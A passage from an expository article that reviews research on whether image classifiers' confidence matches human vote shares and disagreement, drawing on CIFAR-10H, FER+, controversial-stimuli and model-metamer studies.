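|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probability | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Gradient with the hard label "cat" | −0.02 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
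| Gradient with the vote shares | 0.39 | −0.34 | −0.05 |

Only 59% of people chose cat, but training on the hard label pushes the cat score up further. Training on the vote shares instead would push it down, and much more strongly.

With two categories, if the right category's score is ahead by a margin $m$, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which falls as $m$ grows.

| Margin | Probability of the right category | Cross-entropy |
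|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

A network can increase a margin from 2 to 10 by multiplying all its raw scores by five. No picture changes category, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss decreases for every picture the network already sorts correctly.

Mistakes normally limit this growth. Suppose a network has the same margin on 100 training pictures but is wrong on ten of them. The margin that minimises the average loss is then about 2.2, which gives 90% confidence, matching the network's accuracy. At a margin of 10, the average loss would be 1.00 instead of 0.33, because each mistake would have a loss of about 10 nats. If the network is large enough to fit all 100 pictures, however, nothing limits the margin. The network can become 99.995% confident while still getting one in ten new pictures wrong. In *On Calibration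 of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give essentially this explanation for the overconfidence they found in large networks.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that training indefinitely produces the wrong probabilities in logistic regression with more adjustable weights than training examples. They assume each label is random, like an answer from one randomly chosen person, so the ideal probabilities are well short of 0 and 1. But the classifier has enough weights to fit every label, including the unlikely ones. As training continues, the weights' relative sizes settle while their overall size grows without limit, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The loss on new data also grows without limit, and the probabilities never approach the true ones.

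Training on individual people's labels is therefore not enough to make a network's probabilities match vote shares. If the network sees only one answer per picture and memorises it, the effect is much the same as memorising a majority label.

### What early stopping and regularisation change

Engineers can stop training before the scores get too large. Wu and colleagues proved that, with the right stopping time, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. That stopping time depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice, so engineers watch the loss on pictures kept out of training and stop when it starts to rise.

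Stopping training when the cross-entropy on test pictures starts to get worse can leave a network less accurate than it could be. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and its error rate fell from 29% to 27% after that point. An engineer who cared mostly about accuracy would have kept training.

Another option is weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights. The margin stops growing once a further increase would add more to the penalty than it reduces the cross-entropy. In the two-category case, with a penalty of 0.01 times the squared margin, the total loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.8, which gives a probability of 94%. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay beyond the amount that gave the best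 accuracy.

Early stopping and weight decay have similar effects. Wu and colleagues showed that for logistic regression and similar problems, each stopping time has a matching weight-decay penalty. The match is fairly loose, as the weights from the two methods differ in overall size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

Neither method gives the network any information about which pictures people disagree on. Both can bring average confidence down to average accuracy, but the classifier's confidence could still be too low for obvious cats and too high for contested ones.

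### No room for "both" or "neither"

A softmax classifier's probabilities add up to one, and so do its targets, so the gradients on the category scores add up to zero for every picture. When training pushes one category's score up, it pushes the others down by the same total amount. For example, training on the photographs of soldiers that ImageNet labels "pickelhaube" lowers the score for the uniform relative to the helmet, even when the uniform is in plain view.

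If half of the photographs showing both a helmet and a uniform had the label "helmet" and half "uniform", the best output would be 0.5 for each. A blurry photograph of something equally likely to be either would get the same output. A person could explain that the first picture shows both things and the second shows one or the other, but the classifier's probabilities don't distinguish the two cases.

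Engineers can avoid this by treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question, with probability $1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$. The helmet and the uniform could then both get 0.95, and a photograph of a toaster could get 0.02 for every category on the list. This requires labels that record whether each category is present, but ImageNet's original labels give only one category per picture.

A softmax classifier must divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on, even when it is shown a toaster and none of them fits. Training on cats and trucks does nothing to keep the gaps between the toaster's scores small, so one class can receive nearly all the probability. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reports an experiment in which a network trained on handwritten digits was shown pictures of clothing. Its output for some of them had very low entropy, although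 it used a method meant to improve estimates of uncertainty.

The closed list of categories can't explain much of the gap in CIFAR-10H, because the participants had to choose from the same ten as the classifier. It matters more once a system is in use. A driver who sees a sofa on the motorway can say that it's neither a car nor a truck, while a classifier with only those categories has to divide its probability between them.

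### How overconfident are real networks?

Guo and colleagues cite work from 2005 in which neural networks were typically well calibrated, but by 2017 networks had become overconfident. On CIFAR-100, an old five-layer design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had 16.53%. Calibration got worse as the researchers made networks deeper or wider and better as they added weight decay. This fits the account of growing scores, though they didn't claim to have shown causation.

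Size isn't the only cause of overconfidence. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when it has the correct formula and far more examples than weights. With $d$ weights and $n$ examples, the excess of confidence over accuracy is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so doubling the data roughly halves it. In their simulation with 100 weights and 2,000 examples, the model was overconfident at every level of confidence. Roughly speaking, the weights fit some chance patterns in the sample, which makes the categories look easier to separate than they are.

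The proof covers training without regularisation. Overconfidence is common but not mathematically inevitable, because the result depends on the curve that converts scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues constructed another curve that makes the classifier underconfident at some levels.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a large comparison from 2021, found no general trend towards worse calibration in newer or more accurate networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three later designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.094 against 0.038.

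Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but they suggest it may be the networks' design, the huge pre-training datasets, or heavier regularisation. The pattern did not hold when they retrained networks on four kinds of medical image, where higher error again went with worse calibration. A hospital therefore can't assume that a classifier won't be overconfident on scans because the same design wasn't overconfident on ImageNet.

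*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration during training with sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weights change slightly. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, expected calibration error (ECE) on the training pictures and sharpness rose together, peaked at about the same time and then fell.

They explain the link through the margin $m$ by which the right category's score beats its nearest rival. For $K$ categories,

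$$\text{ECE} \le (K - 1) \times \text{average of } e^{-m}$$

and a similar bound holds for sharpness if the scores don't react too strongly to changes in the weights. On training pictures, the margins grow and both bounds shrink towards zero. On a new picture that the network gets wrong, $m$ is negative, and a margin of −5 contributes 148 to the average, so a few confident mistakes are enough to make the bound useless.

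A network that is right about every training picture and certain about all of them is perfectly calibrated on those pictures, which says little about new ones. Morosini and colleagues single out Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes in the weights) that evens out the size of the changes in different directions. They report that it produces unusually large training margins, almost no calibration error in training and severe overconfidence in testing. But their comparison of four optimisers on a larger network shows that Muon is hardly unusual:

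| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test ECE | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000 | 0.081 | 75.2% |
| AdamW | 0.000 | 0.061 | 80.7% |
| Muon | 0.003 | 0.065 | 80.3% |
| SAM | 0.006 | 0.020 | 85.0% |

SAM, which searches for weights around which the loss stays low, did much better than the rest on test pictures. Morosini and colleagues also added terms to the loss that keep margins from collapsing when the picture changes slightly. This cut Muon's test ECE to 0.019, which supports their explanation, at least for small networks and small pictures.

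The same gap between training and testing appears in models that reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) covers seven released models that give a confidence for each pixel. All were overconfident where the researchers could check them. When the researchers trained the part that produces the confidence until its loss was as low as possible, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on others.

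Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can be far more overconfident than the classifiers above. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about photographs with an average confidence of 0.999 but was right 55.6% of the time. Part of this gap may be an artefact of computing confidence from the probabilities of the words in short answers, which can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. Asking the models to state their confidence avoids that problem but measures something else. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports an ECE above 0.25 for stated confidence in most of its tests of models not specifically built for visual reasoning, again mostly because of overconfidence.

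## Does a classifier hesitate where people disagree?

A classifier that is overconfident on average could still help the person checking it, as long as it is less confident about the pictures that people disagree on. Suppose its confidence is 0.999 on pictures that everyone sorts the same way and 0.95 on pictures that people sort differently. Both numbers may be too high, but the checker could start with the pictures scored 0.95.

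Researchers usually test this by correlating the entropy of people's vote shares with either the entropy of the classifier's probabilities or its confidence. The correlation is 1 when the two measurements rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Most studies of image classifiers find a real but weak correlation.

### Weak correlations

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, used three sets of pictures. CIFAR-10H has about fifty votes per picture. They count four to six per picture in the other two, CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H. CIFAR-N adds new human labels to CIFAR pictures, and ImageNet-16H has 4,800 photographs in 16 categories with added visual noise. They trained a small network on four fifths of each CIFAR set and tested it on the rest. For ImageNet-16H they tuned a larger network on the original photographs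 and tested it on the noisy ones.

They also tried several ways of getting an uncertainty estimate out of a network, and ran each with ten random starting points.

| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy training | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| Several networks combined | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Probabilities corrected after training | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
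| DEUP | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Two training methods designed to produce better uncertainty estimates did no better than ordinary training at matching human disagreement. DEUP did much worse, but it is meant to estimate only the uncertainty that comes from a network's lack of knowledge, so there is little reason to expect it to follow that disagreement.

Mendes and colleagues report weak but statistically significant correlations between human and model uncertainty on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, so their conclusion that there is "no correlation" overstates their result. A correlation of 0.24 means that one measurement accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, and 0.35 means about 12%.

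The CIFAR-N result is harder to interpret. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that 747 paid workers labelled the CIFAR-10 part of this dataset. Some batches clearly had more errors than others, possibly because some workers submitted bad labels on purpose. Such labels weaken a correlation, but they seem unlikely to reduce it to 0.003 on their own, so something else may be wrong with this comparison.

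The correlation was also weaker on pictures that people got right and the network got wrong. With ordinary training, it was 0.03 on these pictures in CIFAR-10H, compared with 0.21 on pictures that both got right. On ImageNet-16H, the figures were 0.08 and 0.22. This is a problem for oversight, because these are the pictures on which a person could have corrected the network. The estimates may be imprecise, though, if there were few such pictures.

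The small number of votes per picture and the pictures that everyone labelled the same way limit how high these correlations can go, but the networks had not reached that limit. When Mendes and colleagues retrained the networks with some of the vote shares as soft labels, the correlation rose to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and 0.47 on ImageNet-16H.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight networks from three design families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) on CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ is a collection of small grey photographs of faces. Up to ten people sorted each face into one of eight expressions: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. They trained the networks on hard labels, which for FER+ were the majority labels.

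The rank correlation between human disagreement and network uncertainty ran from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Rank correlation compares only the order of the pictures, from least to most uncertain. If both measurements followed bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.24 would mean that, for two pictures picked at random, the network was less certain about the more disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.55 would mean 69%. Averaging the entropy of all eight networks raised the correlation slightly, to 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+.

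Singh and Pakrashi link the better result on FER+ to its training labels, which came from several people's votes. I'd expect the opposite, because in Cheng, Asi and Duchi's work on logistic regression, majority labels moved a classifier's probabilities further from people's answers.

The two datasets also differ in how much people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, average disagreement is 0.247 on FER+ and 0.075 on CIFAR-10H, so there is more disagreement on FER+ for a correlation to reflect.

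Better ways of calculating uncertainty don't seem to help much. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, measuring human disagreement with the new labels that Beyer and colleagues collected. For almost all the methods, the rank correlation between uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. Many pictures tie, so the highest possible correlation is below 1, but nobody knows how far below.

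Mucsányi and colleagues also examined whether a classifier's uncertainty reveals its cause. A classifier may be uncertain because the picture is ambiguous or because it has seen too few pictures like it. With $M$ networks, one can split the entropy of their average probabilities $\bar p$ into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D$$

The first part is the average of the networks' individual entropies, and $D$ measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks both give cat and dog 0.5 each, $D$ is zero and all the entropy is in the first part. If one is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog, their average prediction is the same, but all the entropy is in $D$. The uncertainty of a group of people can be split in the same way. In theory, the first part reflects ambiguous pictures and $D$ reflects a lack of knowledge. But the two parts ranked ImageNet pictures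 in much the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split. A checker therefore can't use them to tell whether a picture needs a second opinion or the classifier needs more training.

Changing what the network learns may help more. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks to sort pictures and also to judge how plausible each picture is. An ordinary softmax ignores the overall level of the raw scores, but these networks use it. The probability of seeing picture $x$ at all is proportional to

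$$e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}$$

so a picture with low scores in every category counts as unlikely. The researchers varied the balance between the two tasks over 11 settings. On CIFAR-10H, a mixture of the two gave a lower cross-entropy with people's vote shares than either task alone. Some of this gain could come from less extreme probabilities in general, which would lower the cross-entropy even if the network were no better at picking out disputed pictures.

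### Do half of all pictures divide people but not networks?

Singh and Pakrashi's most striking result comes from counting how often all the people chose the same category for a picture, and how often all eight networks did.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and networks both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, networks unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, networks divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
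| People and networks both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They call the pictures in the second row a "critical failure case", because people would ask for an expert to review them but the networks' output would give no reason to do so. These pictures would make up half of CIFAR-10H.

However, a CIFAR-10H picture counts as divided if even one voter dissents, and each picture has about 51 human voters but only eight networks. If each voter slipped 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, 51 voters would be unanimous on 35.7% of perfectly clear pictures, and eight voters on $0.98^8 = 85\%$. The observed figures are 35.7% for the people and 83.5% for the networks. The 2% rate is an illustration, not an estimate of how often people slip, but it shows that the number of voters alone could produce nearly the whole difference.

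Real disagreement is concentrated on the harder pictures, so eight people are less likely to be unanimous than in this illustration. The average participant disagreed with CIFAR-10's label 5% of the time. Eight such people would be unanimous on between 66% ($0.95^8$) and about 85% of pictures. The networks' 83.5% is near the top of this range. A gap probably remains, but it is at most about 17 percentage points, rather than the 48 suggested by the original comparison.

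Most of the "divided" pictures were also barely divided. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, gave each CIFAR-10H picture a score based on its votes:

$$1 - (\text{share for the dataset's label}) + (\text{largest share for any other category})$$

The score is 0 for a unanimous vote that matches the label and 2 for a unanimous vote that contradicts it. If the blurry photograph from the earlier example is labelled "cat", its score is $1 - 0.59 + 0.35 = 0.76$. More than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1, which means at most four dissenters among 51 votes. At least two thirds of the pictures that Singh and Pakrashi count as dividing people must therefore have had four dissenters or fewer. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) used a stricter test and found that only 886 of the 10,000 pictures had an entropy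 of at least 0.25.

The 50.4% figure is also weak evidence of whether people and networks find the same pictures difficult. People were divided on 64.4% of pictures, and the networks were unanimous on 83.5%. If these were independent, both would happen on 53.8% of pictures, only slightly more than the 50.4% observed.

A better test is to compare the networks' behaviour on the two kinds of picture. On CIFAR-10H, the networks disagreed with each other on 7% of the pictures that people agreed on and 22% of those that people disagreed on. On FER+, the figures were 19% and 54%. In both cases, the networks were about three times as likely to disagree where people did.

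Disagreement between networks is more informative than agreement. People were divided on 85% of the CIFAR-10H pictures that divided the networks, and on 60% of those where the networks were unanimous, barely less than the 64% for all pictures. A checker can therefore treat a split between networks as a sign that people would probably disagree, but can't assume people would agree whenever the networks do.

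### A fairer comparison

FER+ has at most ten human votes per picture, so comparing them with eight networks is more reasonable. People were unanimous on 28.0% of the faces, and the networks on 56.3%. If each voter had a 12% chance of dissenting on every face, ten voters would be unanimous on 28% of faces and eight voters on 36%. If some faces were harder than others but ten voters were still unanimous on 28%, the figure for eight would be lower than 36%. Having fewer voters therefore can't explain the networks' 56.3%.

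Training probably explains part of why the networks agree with each other more often than people do. Each network was trained on majority labels, so its answer is more like a panel's majority vote than one person's opinion. Eight panels would agree more often than eight people because a majority vote leaves out minority opinions. The networks also learned from the same faces and labels, so their answers are far from independent.

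Unanimity doesn't measure how confident each network is, so Singh and Pakrashi also looked at pictures on which the eight networks' average confidence was above 0.95. The table gives people's average disagreement on the scale from 0 to 1. The figures for the remaining pictures can be calculated from the other two.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures above 0.95 | 84.0% | 49.1% |
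| People's disagreement, all pictures | 0.075 | 0.247 |
| People's disagreement, above 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| People's disagreement, the rest | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The networks hardly ever disagreed with each other above the threshold, with an average disagreement of 0.009 on CIFAR-10H and 0.015 on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that a threshold does little to remove ambiguity, and that the pictures people found ambiguous "largely end up above the threshold". The second conclusion holds for CIFAR-10H, where pictures above 0.95 account for about 64% of people's total disagreement, but not for FER+, where they account for only about 31%. In both datasets, people disagreed at least twice as much about the pictures below the threshold as about those above it, so high confidence is some indication that people would agree.

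### What the gap costs

A classifier that is confident about a disputed picture may still be right. On CIFAR-10H, the people were divided and the networks unanimous on 5,044 pictures, and the networks were wrong about only 8 of them. Someone who wanted only correct labels would have gained almost nothing by reviewing these pictures.

On FER+, the networks were wrong about 103 of the 1,195 such faces, or 8.6%. When the people and the networks were both divided, most networks were wrong about 497 of 1,376 faces, or 36%. Reviewing only the faces on which the networks disagreed would have caught 497 of these 600 errors.

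The correct answer on FER+ is the majority label. If five people see sadness and four see fear, a network that answers "fear" is counted as wrong. Nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt, so some of the 103 errors may be reasonable answers.

Singh and Pakrashi consider the objection that the gap doesn't matter as long as the classifier and most people choose the same label. They reply that ignoring the gap is safe only when someone knows the truth, which nobody yet does in real use. Their reply is stronger for faces than for CIFAR-10H, where the networks' unanimous answers were nearly always right. But even a correct label can leave out information a checker needs. For example, a doctor may want to know that a third of colleagues would give a different diagnosis, whichever diagnosis is right.

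As classifiers improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are also harder for people to catch because a larger share of them are on pictures that people find difficult too. Zhang and Evans trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that, as accuracy rose during training, the misclassified pictures scored higher and higher on their measure of human uncertainty. For leading classifiers built to resist deliberate tampering with the picture, the average score of misclassified pictures was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all pictures.

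This is only a tendency. When Zhang and Evans left out the 2% of pictures with the most uncertain votes, the accuracy of one such classifier rose from 89.7% to 90.3%. It had therefore misclassified about 80 of the 200 pictures left out, four times its usual error rate, but its other 950 or so errors were on pictures that people found easier.

### Larger models

Most of the networks above are small by current standards. Evidence from larger models is mixed, and much of it comes from text.

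*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) describes a larger image model with a separate component that predicts the model's loss on each picture. The model was trained on ImageNet-21k, a much bigger collection than the usual ImageNet, without any vote shares. Its predicted loss was still higher on pictures to which Beyer and colleagues' annotators gave several labels or none. Given one such picture and one clear picture, it predicted a higher loss for the first about 70% of the time.

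Vision-language models did worse in the most direct test. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 pairs of items. Each pair presented the same statement twice, once with a photograph and once with a sentence describing the photograph. The same five people judged both versions, deciding whether the statement was true, false or impossible to tell, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers then gave the items to 13 models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and calculated the entropy of each model's probabilities for the three answers.

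The median rank correlation between the models' entropy and human uncertainty was 0.235 for text and 0.147 for photographs. Human uncertainty means either how much the five people disagreed or how unsure they said they were. For text, 88% of the correlations were statistically significant, and for photographs 54% were. With 225 items, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.13 to be significant, so some of the non-significant correlations may be real but too weak to detect. Five votes per item also give only a rough measure of disagreement, which weakens the correlations.

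Eleven of the 13 models were less certain about photographs than about text, as measured by entropy, while people's disagreement showed no clear overall change. The models' uncertainty also matched people's less well for photographs, and overconfidence alone doesn't explain this. Accuracy was much lower too. The best model for photographs agreed with the majority label only 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the best model for text.

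People were fairly confident even on items they disagreed about. Their average confidence was about 4.7 out of 6 when they split three to two, compared with about 5.4 when all five agreed. A model that perfectly matched each person's confidence would therefore be only slightly less confident on split items. To warn a checker that others would disagree, a model has to predict disagreement directly.

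Larger models did not consistently come closer to people's answers on photographs. In the Gemma 3 family, the average total variation distance from the vote shares was 0.56 with 4 billion parameters, 0.46 with 12 billion and 0.48 with 27 billion. In the InternVL3.5 family, it was 0.39, 0.41 and 0.39 with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Riedler and colleagues chose only items that earlier annotators of the text had marked as impossible to tell, so the numbers might differ for easier items.

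*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, but only on text. The models predicted what share of people would label a post as hate speech, see a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. Across 30 combinations of task and method, larger models were better at predicting the majority label, which is what ordinary accuracy measures, in 87% of cases. In 73% they were better at predicting which items people disagreed about, and in only 57% were they better at matching the vote shares on the most disputed items.

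Training models to reason about problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics, made them worse at predicting human disagreement. In 50 matched comparisons on the most disputed items, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts only 18% of the time. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples on which two large models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary model considered how people's backgrounds might differ.

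Other work on language models is more encouraging. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reports nine measures of uncertainty that correlate strongly with disagreement among people on multiple-choice questions. One is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Riedler and colleagues found weak correlations using much the same measure, so the choice of questions and models matters a lot. In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) found that some measures that matched people well did so less closely in larger models. Combining several measures gave a similar match that depended less on model size.

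## What happens when people agree and the classifier does not?

People can also agree about a picture while a classifier is confident that it shows something else. This seldom happens with ordinary test pictures. For example, Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks disagreed with each other on only 7% of the CIFAR-10H pictures that people agreed on. Researchers who want to study such cases usually have to create them.

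### Searching for disagreement

If two classifiers are each right on 95% of test pictures, both must be right on at least 90% of them, so the test reveals little about how they differ. They may have learned quite different rules. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a classifier that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the picture, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. It would do well on test photographs from the same sources but might classify a lion photographed with a phone as a pet.

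Their solution is to search for images on which two classifiers confidently disagree, which they call controversial stimuli. In its simplest form, the search maximises

$$c = \min\{p_1(A),\ p_2(B)\}$$

where $p_1(A)$ is the probability the first classifier gives to category $A$ and $p_2(B)$ is the probability the second gives to category $B$. If the first gives "lion" 0.95 and the second gives "race car" 0.90, the score is 0.90. If both are sure it's a lion, the score is close to zero. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. At least one of the two classifiers must be wrong about the resulting image, whatever people say it shows.

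Golan and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's categories. When both classifiers were trained only to sort pictures, the images mostly looked meaningless to people. This is a clear failure, but it is a weak test of where the boundary between two categories lies, because classifiers trained to tell cats from trucks don't learn to distinguish objects from noise.

The models that best predicted people's answers over all the images had also learned what pictures in general look like. Even these models predicted a participant's answers less well than the other participants' answers did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures alone, a conventional classifier predicted people's answers best, so which model looked most human depended on the test images.

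### A test with recognisable images

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied the method to larger classifiers and made images that people could sort. They chose four ImageNet classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. Changes to a picture that are too faint for people to notice can alter an ordinary classifier's answer, so in adversarial training engineers make such changes on purpose and train the classifier to give the right answer anyway. Here the changes could shift each pixel by up to 4/255 of its full range. A classifier that ignores differences people can't see might be expected to draw its category boundaries where people do.

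The researchers adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, rather than changing pixels directly. This kept the results looking like objects of some kind. They used four animal categories (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicle categories (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Four classifiers make six pairs, and eight categories make 56 ordered pairs, so three images for each combination came to 1,008.

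Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, and every image received ten judgments. They chose between the two categories that the classifiers had favoured and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each classifier's favoured category matched an individual person's choice on the images made to target that classifier. The last column shows how often the majority answer of the other nine people matched that person's choice.

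| | Four classifiers | Other people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Images on which all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% | 100% |
| Answers people were certain of | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The classifiers did no better when people were unanimous or certain, so human indecision can't explain the result.

Reznik and colleagues also used a measure that takes confidence into account and runs from −1 to 1. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, which is weak but above chance. The two transformers scored 0.02 and 0.07, neither reliably different from zero. A classifier's confidence in its answer therefore gave little indication of whether people would share it.

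### Did the images guarantee failure?

Because the researchers built these images to make classifiers fail, they ran a simulation to check whether failure was inevitable. They simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with enough random variation to reproduce the disagreement among the real participants. On images targeting that classifier, it matched the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. A classifier that shared people's boundaries would therefore have done well, because the search could only have succeeded by making the other classifier wrong.

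This answers the objection for any single classifier, but not for the four together. Each image had only two possible answers, and the two targeted classifiers always gave opposite ones, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The four scores therefore had to average 50% whatever people said. They also had to average 50% on the unanimous images, where one classifier agreed with all ten people and the other with none.

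The experiment found no classifier that was clearly more humanlike than the other three, although it could have detected one. It also showed that each of the four makes confident errors that a search can find, but not how common those errors are. Even if all four matched people on 99% of everyday photographs, the search would target the other 1%, and each classifier would still score about 50% if they were equally fallible.

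The images aimed at other classifiers are better evidence of a general gap, because nothing fixes the average agreement on them. The four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on these images. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 more adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These classifiers matched people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. If the 17 classifiers' errors were spread evenly over clear and disputed images, they chose the majority answer on about 73% of images.

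The 17 classifiers also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time. Comparing two of them would have exposed many of the errors, though not those they shared. Classifiers that were larger, more accurate or more resistant to small changes didn't reliably agree more with people.

The 67.3% figure comes from images chosen because two similar classifiers disagreed about them, so it isn't an estimate of performance on photographs from a hospital or a road. Participants couldn't answer "both" or "neither", so someone who chose "lion" over "garbage truck" may have thought the image looked only slightly more like a lion, and the researchers describe some of the shapes as ambiguous. The classifiers had all been trained to resist one type of small change to an image, so classifiers trained for other kinds of robustness might give a different result. No one can yet search for images that target a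 particular person, so people may have weaknesses of their own that this method would miss.

### Images a network can't tell apart

A classifier can also treat two images as the same when people see nothing in common. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such images, which they call model metamers. They recorded a network's internal activity at one stage as it processed a photograph. Starting from random noise, they changed the pixels until the resulting image produced almost the same activity at that stage. Since every later stage depends only on that activity, the classifier gives the new image the same label as the photograph, with nearly the same probabilities.

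People then sorted the new images into 16 categories. Images matched at an early stage looked much like the original, and people recognised them. Those matched at the last stages often looked like noise, and people did little better than guess when the images were made using the standard networks. A checker could not spot these images from the classifier's confidence, which would be about as high as for a clear photograph.

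Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that better resisted small changes to their input images did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). This fits what Reznik and colleagues found with a different method.

Many of these failures seem to be specific to one network. Other networks usually couldn't recognise the images either, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched one image to several networks at once. Images from the late stages of a single network remained unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks could look natural.

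People might have these private blind spots too. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have them, because changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks. They can't directly test whether people have them, because nobody can record a person's brain activity in enough detail.

### Do classifiers make the same mistakes as people?

Researchers can also compare errors on images that nobody designed to fool a particular classifier. If a person and a classifier are each right about 80% of the images, they may be wrong about the same 20% or about different ones. Error consistency measures the overlap. As Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, define it,

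$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

where $p_{obs}$ is the fraction of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{exp}$ is the fraction expected if their errors were unrelated. With two accuracies of 80%, $p_{exp}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If they are both right or both wrong on 78% of the images, $\kappa$ is 0.10 divided by 0.32, or about 0.31. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if one is "dog" and the other is "oven".

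The usual test has 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures, such as silhouettes, sketches and noisy photographs. In one set, each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. People classify these pictures by shape about 96% of the time, while many classifiers use texture. On these pictures, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports an error consistency with people of 0.066 for a network that classified by shape 20.5% of the time and 0.195 for one that did so 81.4% of the time.

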